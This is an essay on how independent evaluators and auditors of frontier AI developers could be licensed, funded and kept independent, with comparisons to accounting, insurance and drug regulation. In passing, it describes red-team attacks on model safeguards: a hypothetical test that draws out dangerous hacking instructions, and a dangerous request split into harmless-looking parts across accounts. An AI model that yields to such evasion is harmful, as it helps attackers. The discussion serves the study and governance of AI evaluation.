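Two federal proposals would require evaluations and license the evaluators. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would require frontier models to be assessed for catastrophic risks twice a year, mainly by IVOs licensed by CAISI. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require similar assessments of very large developers by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

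CAISI would be an awkward choice to license evaluators because it tests models itself. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves evaluators should not also perform evaluations, because that creates a conflict of interest. CAISI's small budget and changes of leadership would also make licensing harder. A better-funded and more stable agency could do the job, but a licence granted under political pressure would be weak evidence of an evaluator's quality.

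The discussion draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, evaluators might refuse to assess models that could cause enormous harm, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But an evaluator that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful. The draft would override some state AI laws, so its effect on accountability would depend partly on which state duties it replaced.

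### Europe and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions. A signatory does not need one if its model is similar to a model already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered unattractive terms.

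The European Commission's AI Office, which checks compliance with the EU's AI Act, is working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. In July 2026 it proposed a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts generally supported the proposal but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence.

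Much will depend on how the AI Office combines the scores. If it averaged them, an evaluator with 90 points for skill and 30 for independence would score 60, the same as one with 60 for each. A minimum score for independence would prevent evaluators from making up for a serious conflict of interest with technical skill. Readers would also learn more from a published score for each criterion than from a pass or fail.

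The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the earliest deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are due to choose their auditors before they know the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. Hiring early gives auditors time to prepare, but the choice of firm could limit what they can check before the standards are set.

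The Accord calls for outside assessments without defining who can perform them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could both keep this promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain customers if accreditation became a requirement. Her description of the gap is still persuasive, because a developer could exploit it as she describes. Her commercial interest matters more when she recommends accreditation as part of the solution.

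### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would give outsiders a clearer idea of how much an audit establishes. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its secrets and how it decides what is safe.

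The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of its risks | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
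| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a broad examination of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These labels, like the proposed three-level scale for access, would give readers more information than the phrase "third-party evaluation". They would also make clear that no current audit can rule out deception by the developer.

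The assurance levels do not measure independence either, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules for it. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between companies and auditing firms in either direction would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for favourable auditors. An accreditation programme would certify auditors for different specialities, and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

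An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. An auditor might conclude that a model is safe as long as the developer uses a particular monitoring system. If the developer replaced that system a month later, the conclusion would lapse until somebody checked the new one. This approach suits AI better than an annual certificate, though it requires auditors to know about every relevant change.

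Some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but these co-authors are also among the few people who know what such audits involve. The proposal acknowledges that the two highest levels need more research before anyone can carry them out.

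### Premature standards and box-ticking

Business groups argue that governments are setting up auditing before anyone knows how to do it well. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber's members might have to pay for such audits, but its objection matches what independent researchers say about the state of the science.

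Waiting also has a drawback, since developers already publish outside evaluations and readers have no official way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with requirements that officials can check now, such as technical expertise, documented procedures and declarations of conflicts. The approving body would add requirements on testing methods as researchers showed which methods worked. Rules on conflicts of interest do not have to wait for better tests, because officials can find out whether an evaluator owns shares in a developer without knowing how to measure deception in a model.

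Companies may also satisfy the rules without changing anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of some AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found only 18 with a published audit. The others may not have broken the law, because it lets employers decide whether it covers their use of a tool.

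The New York example is evidence against vague definitions more than against audits in general. Illinois avoids part of the problem by using revenue and computing power to define which developers need an audit. But a fixed threshold for computing power could leave out a highly capable model that a developer trained more efficiently. The audit itself could also become box-ticking if evaluators complete the same checklist each year and never look for dangers that aren't on it.

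### Scarce evaluators and capture

The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues note that it overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. METR spent about 27 weeks of staff time investigating research speed at Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of how many people regular assessments would need. Assessing six developers twice a year with the same effort would take about 330 weeks of staff time, or roughly seven full-time people. But METR studied only one main question. If a full assessment covered ten questions of similar difficulty, evaluators would need about 70 people with different specialities.

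A wealthy industry could reach that number, though not immediately. Training and professional certificates could help, and so could letting small evaluators work together under one that takes responsibility for the result. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make the shortage worse at first.

Scarcity also increases the risk of capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the people who regulate it. SB 813 requires California to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help develop its criteria. The state needs the engineers' technical knowledge, and competitors may expose one another's self-serving proposals. But all developers might prefer criteria that favour cheap, narrow tests. Existing evaluators could also write standards around their own methods, making it hard for an organisation with a different view of the risks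 to qualify.

Cost is already a barrier to new evaluators. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and OpenAI provided this for free. The model METR used for its analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack. To do comparable work, a new evaluator would need to raise a large sum or accept free access, which would make it depend on the developer.

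Accreditation would add fees, paperwork and inspections. American auditing lost many small firms after the 2002 reforms. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for public companies between 2001 and 2008. Those that left tended to be lower quality than those that stayed, so the reforms seem to have removed some bad auditors. AI has only a few established evaluators, and similar burdens could keep out good new ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest scaling requirements to an evaluator's size, so that a small organisation could show detailed procedures and conflict declarations instead of employing a compliance department.

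New evaluators also make the threat of losing accreditation more believable. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, cheated on its inspections, the authorities fined it but let it keep auditing. Barring it would have left three firms to audit most of America's largest companies. An AI regulator with only three qualified evaluators would face a similar problem if one of them produced a misleading report.

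## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A licensed evaluator can still depend on the company it judges. In Illinois, developers will hire and pay their own auditors, and evaluators approved by California can take a market-rate fee from the companies they assess. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer can look for the most lenient evaluator that meets it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in AI Frontiers that governments would struggle to stop this by revoking licences. An agency would need great expertise to tell a lenient judgement from a reasonable one, and an agency with that expertise would have less reason to rely on private evaluators.

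### Four separate decisions

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who selects it, who sets the scope of its work and who controls publication. A reform can change one of these and leave the developer in charge of the rest. For example, Transluce charges OpenAI nothing, but OpenAI still decides which models Transluce may study. Conversely, Britain's financial regulator can order an expert review of a bank and appoint the reviewer itself, while the bank pays. Paying gives the bank little influence, because it cannot switch to another reviewer.

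| Design | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | How a developer could still influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire of a licensed evaluator | Developer | Developer | The contract, within any legal minimum | The contract, within any legal minimum | Choose a lenient evaluator |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Developers, through a legal levy | Fund administrator | Evaluator, with an oversight body's approval | Oversight body, under fixed rules | Lobby over fees and rules; delay access |
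| Voluntary industry fund | Developers, by choice | Fund | Fund and evaluator | Depends on the fund's rules | Stop contributing |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, but the developer chooses the insurer | Insurer | Insurer and developer, unless the law requires disclosure | Choose an optimistic insurer |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors, by deciding whom to fund | Evaluator, within the grant and its access | Evaluator, within the terms of access | Refuse access |
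| Research without permission | The researcher's own funders | Nobody; researchers choose themselves | Researcher, but only on public products | Researcher | Close accounts or threaten to sue |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Government | Institute, by agreement with the developer where testing is voluntary | Institute, within any such agreement | Refuse access where the law allows it |

Under any of these payment arrangements, an evaluator can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer consents or a law requires it.

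### How a compulsory fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for having developers fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay instead of taxpayers because developers profit from the products and know most about the risks, but may spend too little on understanding them.

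A law would require payment in advance and let the fund pursue companies that did not pay. Each fee would reflect the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families a company has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. Suppose the fund spends $24 million a year assessing six developers twice each, at $2 million per assessment, and another $12 million on repeat tests, research and administration. It would need $36 million a year, or an average of $6 million per developer. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its evaluation partnership with Accenture.

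Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, as one does for the levy that funds America's accounting oversight board. Independent auditors would check its accounts every year. The administrator would operate under the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance, so the people who decide which evaluators are qualified would not also assign the work.

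Evaluators would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids that were technically weak or insecure, then compare prices. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not propose a replacement. The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, and would not need to see the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures would bias them against the developer.

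Kalkar and colleagues would match evaluators to the work by competence and then use rotation or competitive selection if several qualified. The reform in Gujarat, by contrast, included random assignment. A committee can make sure that virologists test for biological risks, but it could also favour familiar firms, and developers could lobby its members. Drawing lots among the qualified evaluators would keep most of the benefit of matching and remove much of the committee's discretion.

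A lottery works less well when few evaluators qualify. Suppose one of five qualified evaluators is lenient and a developer knows which. Under the present system, the developer can hire that evaluator every time, but a lottery would assign it only 20% of the time. If only two evaluators qualify, the chance rises to 50%. The developer could also try to win over both in advance, for example by giving them other work.

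The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether a developer had fixed a problem. Written rules would determine when to spend it, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. Both might want to, because a second test can embarrass the evaluator as well as the developer. Without the reserve, an administrator who was short of money might cut repeat tests first, since nobody would immediately notice.

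Another part of the fund would support new evaluators and shared testing methods, which would help with the underinvestment in benchmarks that Esposito and Zhang describe. For example, a benchmark maker that captures 20% of the total benefit will reject a $3 million improvement worth $10 million to society, because its own share is only $2 million. Two of Kalkar's co-authors organise a project that supplies shared testing methods, so they could gain from such grants, but the economic argument does not depend on who receives them.

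Under the plan, the licensing body would see the full report, while the public would get only a structured statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Readers would still have to trust somebody who had seen the evidence, but it would be a public overseer instead of the developer.

Nobody has tried such a fund for AI evaluation, and most of the institutions it needs do not exist. Brundage and colleagues considered pooled funds, industry levies, and payment by insurers or business customers. They called for urgent research but declined to recommend any of these options, because evidence on how well they work is limited.

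### An unfavourable draft under two systems

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in four weeks. An evaluator spends two weeks attacking the model's safeguards and gets dangerous hacking instructions in 6 of 20 attempts. The evaluator concludes in its draft report that the safeguards are inadequate.

Under direct hire, the developer chose this evaluator and agreed on the scope with it. The developer replies, perhaps correctly, that few real attackers have the testers' skill. It asks the evaluator to write that "experts found limited weaknesses" and to move the six successful attacks to a confidential appendix. The evaluator may agree, because each change seems defensible and it wants to test the next model.

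If the evaluator refuses, their contract lets the developer keep the report private. The developer then blocks the six known attacks and hires another firm to retest them. The second firm accurately reports that the safeguards stopped all six, but nobody has looked for other attacks. Customers read only the second report.

Under pooled payment, the administrator has drawn the evaluator by lot from several qualified firms, and the developer paid its fee months earlier. The developer can make the same argument about the testers' skill, but it has to put its objection on record. If the two sides cannot agree, a panel of other evaluators, paid from the reserve, examines the dispute. Kalkar and colleagues propose such a panel for disputed findings, and a separate arbitrator who could order a developer to provide information.

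The developer still fixes the six weaknesses, but the reserve then pays for new attacks as well as a check of the old ones. Suppose the testers now succeed in 1 of 20 attempts. The public statement says the safeguards were inadequate at first, the developer improved them, and some weakness remains. The evaluator's income next year does not depend on whether the developer liked this wording.

The difference would matter even if the developer had changed nothing between the two reports. In the earlier example of selective publication, a reader who saw one favourable report and assumed it was the only one would be 73% confident that the model was good. A reader who also knew of an unfavourable report from another evaluator should be only 43% confident.

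A developer would still have some influence under pooled payment. It could provide information slowly, offer jobs to the evaluator's staff, or release the model regardless of the evaluation unless the law prevented it. Pooled payment would also make it harder for a developer to respond to an evaluator's mistakes. A developer that hires its evaluator directly can replace an incompetent firm, but under pooled payment it would have to wait for the panel and might miss its release date. The fund would therefore need short deadlines for appeals as well as strict rules on who can select an evaluator.

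### What earlier funds show about capture

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), published a year before Kalkar and colleagues' plan, proposed a voluntary version. Leading companies would each put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. A single $10 million contribution would equal CAISI's annual budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long.

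A voluntary fund could start without a new law. But a company could stop contributing after a harsh report, and everyone working for the fund would know it. The suggested formula would also undercharge developers that rent computing power instead of building data centres, because they would have little capital spending.

Compulsory fees make it harder for companies to stop funding an evaluator, but they do not end the industry's influence. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they cannot choose a different reviewer. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates goals such as review deadlines with the industry. Companies can therefore influence how quickly reviewers work without influencing any particular decision. They also still run or commission the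 trials. Similarly, if an AI fund only paid experts to review developers' own tests, developers would still control the testing.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, took another approach with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta pays for the board through a trust that it cannot revoke, and its first commitment was $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract early without the trustees' agreement. This makes it hard for Meta to punish a member for an unwelcome decision. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends entirely on Meta to top up the trust, so its members have more reason to worry about the company's opinion as the money runs low. An AI evaluation fund could reduce this pressure by always holding enough money for several years.

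The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review the research, independently of the sponsors and each other. Funders with different interests can check one another, but if the government withdrew, the institute would depend on the companies whose products cause some of the pollution. In AI, public money would also be a weaker check if the government wanted its own country's developers to win.

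Companies may also keep such a system from starting. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the securities regulator to study the idea first, and the regulator never adopted it.

### Making an insurer pay for its mistakes

A fund can make an evaluator indifferent to the result, but Weil wants the evaluator to lose money if it underestimates a risk. He proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a senior fellow, republished his essay but has also published a detailed case against relying on insurers.

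Under his proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could afford to pay. An insurer would then assess the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and set a premium. If the premium was too low, the insurer would lose money on claims, and if it was too high, the developer would choose another insurer. The insurer would keep monitoring the developer and could demand safety improvements as a condition of continued cover.

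Each policy would normally last a year and cover the whole company, so minor model updates would not require a new contract. A major training run, or a decision to let the public download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers charge more when they cannot judge a risk, so developers would have a financial reason to be open with them.

Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, an arrangement that resembles the conflict of interest in AI. He argues that it still works because buyers are usually the people a product might hurt, so they demand safe products. But an AI model could enable an attack on people who never bought or used it, and customers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

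The developer would still choose its insurer, and this could favour optimistic assessments even if every insurer were honest. Suppose a developer's true expected losses are $50 million a year. Five insurers estimate them independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $10 million. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $38 million. If each insurer bases its price on its own estimate, the developer will tend to buy from one that has underestimated the losses by about a quarter. Experienced insurers correct for this, but they learn how large the correction should be from claims, which could take many years to arrive if serious accidents are rare.

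### Losses too large to insure

An insurer's incentive to assess a risk also depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If the developer's insurance policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $20 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million a year preventing the catastrophe, even though society would save far more than that on average.

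Current policies are much smaller than $2 billion. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies. Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires in different towns are mostly independent.

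In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes an insurance requirement designed for these conditions. Only the few leading developers would have to buy cover, with limits of $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Governments would therefore push developers to create a mutual, an insurer they owned together, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the developers did not. Developers could not use captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its owner.

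A mutual insurer would bring back part of the conflict of interest, because the companies it assesses would also own it. But each owner would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to object if a rival is careless. Trout cites evidence that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers. Nuclear power companies created a mutual, and a separate specialist insurer employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on their findings.

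The members of a mutual could still share an interest in low standards. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering a whole industry could limit claims by keeping normal practice undemanding. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, would remove this incentive. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and could benefit from more demand for insurance, though the company did not fund the paper.

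Other proposals deal with losses above the limit of any insurance policy. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot afford. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both would put more money at risk, but no private arrangement could cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He accepts that in the most extreme cases insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he wants public oversight for those cases.

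### Sparse data and competition on price

The strongest evidence against relying on insurers comes from insurance against hacking. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how these insurers lacked data because most victims did not have to report attacks. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

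Competition then discouraged careful assessments. Many insurers relied on questionnaires because customers and brokers disliked more intrusive checks and could go to a competitor. The questionnaires missed important technical details, so insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A customer that improved its security often paid no less than one that did not. An AI developer could similarly prefer an insurer that asked for a completed questionnaire over one that wanted three weeks of access to its models.

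Weil replies that insurers have never waited for perfect data. They covered satellites before they had a history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Trout adds that insurers have priced hacking risks fairly well overall. In 2017, the year of two major global attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in the American market.

These findings are compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism. An insurer can profit by charging every customer enough to cover the average loss, without knowing which customers are dangerous. That would not provide the accurate assessment of each developer that Weil wants. Trout argues that even rough pricing could help by making risky activity more expensive, and that insurers could require known precautions without measuring their exact value. This is a good argument for insurance as one source of pressure on developers, but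 a weaker one for making insurers the main evaluators.

Insurers may also want to keep findings private. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had failed, because victims could use the information in court. An AI insurer that found a serious flaw might demand a repair without telling the public. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Without that rule, compulsory insurance could make evaluations more careful without making them public.

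### Donors and their priorities

Philanthropy already funds much of the evaluation that developers don't pay for. Donors can support work that no customer would buy, such as testing for a danger that would harm only third parties. They also usually have less control over the evaluator than a company that provides free computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats grant money as under the evaluator's control for the period of the grant, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will, but treats a developer's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

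The same paper examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the necessary computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent. A grant can therefore replace a developer's fee without making the evaluator fully independent, if the developer still provides the models for free.

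Even a donor that never asks to see a draft report can decline to renew its grant. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small for the work needed. An endowment would give more security, but an evaluator that costs $10 million a year and can safely spend 4% of its endowment annually would need $250 million.

Donors' main influence is over which questions evaluators ask. Many donors in this field worry about catastrophes, while Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators give too little attention to everyday harms in workplaces, schools and public services. An evaluator funded to study a model's biological weapons risks can report its results honestly while nobody checks whether the same model treats job applicants fairly. Funders with different priorities would help more than a rule against interfering with reports, because such a rule can't make donors pay for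 tests they consider unimportant.

Some donors also have a financial stake in AI companies. A fund that pooled many donors' money and let a separate committee award the grants would weaken the link between any one donor and any one evaluator. It would not help much if most of the donors held shares in the same companies, so donors would still need to disclose their holdings.

### Testing without the developer's permission

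Researchers who test a public product without permission avoid the developer's control over payment, selection, scope and publication. Their independence also improves some tests. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a developer notices when somebody splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts and sends them from several accounts. Staff who know about the test may watch those accounts more closely. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment would undermine such tests, and that researchers may have to break the company's terms of use to run them.

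Researchers who break those terms can lose their accounts or face legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to protect good-faith researchers from both, because a researcher whose account is suspended halfway through a study may be unable to finish it, even if the developer has promised not to sue. The paper also suggested that developers could let independent institutions such as universities decide which researchers qualify. If developers decided for themselves, they could protect friendly researchers and exclude critics.

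Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it may not cover research on biased or harmful answers instead of security flaws.

Developers reasonably worry that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting only people who follow established good practice, and want to avoid leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. A workable rule could require researchers to avoid other users' data, stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and give the developer time to fix it before publishing. The rule would also need to set a fixed limit on that time, or a developer could delay publication indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

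Legal protection would not let outsiders test unreleased models or read internal records. European law does let approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate. Kalkar and colleagues use these rules as a model for evaluators' access to AI developers.

Even tests of public models usually run on the developer's computers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could record an evaluator's secret questions and use them in training. It could also give evaluators a different version of the model from the one customers use. The paper suggests labelling each version with an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. A researcher could then check that two tests used the same version, if someone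 independent could verify that the developer applied the labels honestly.
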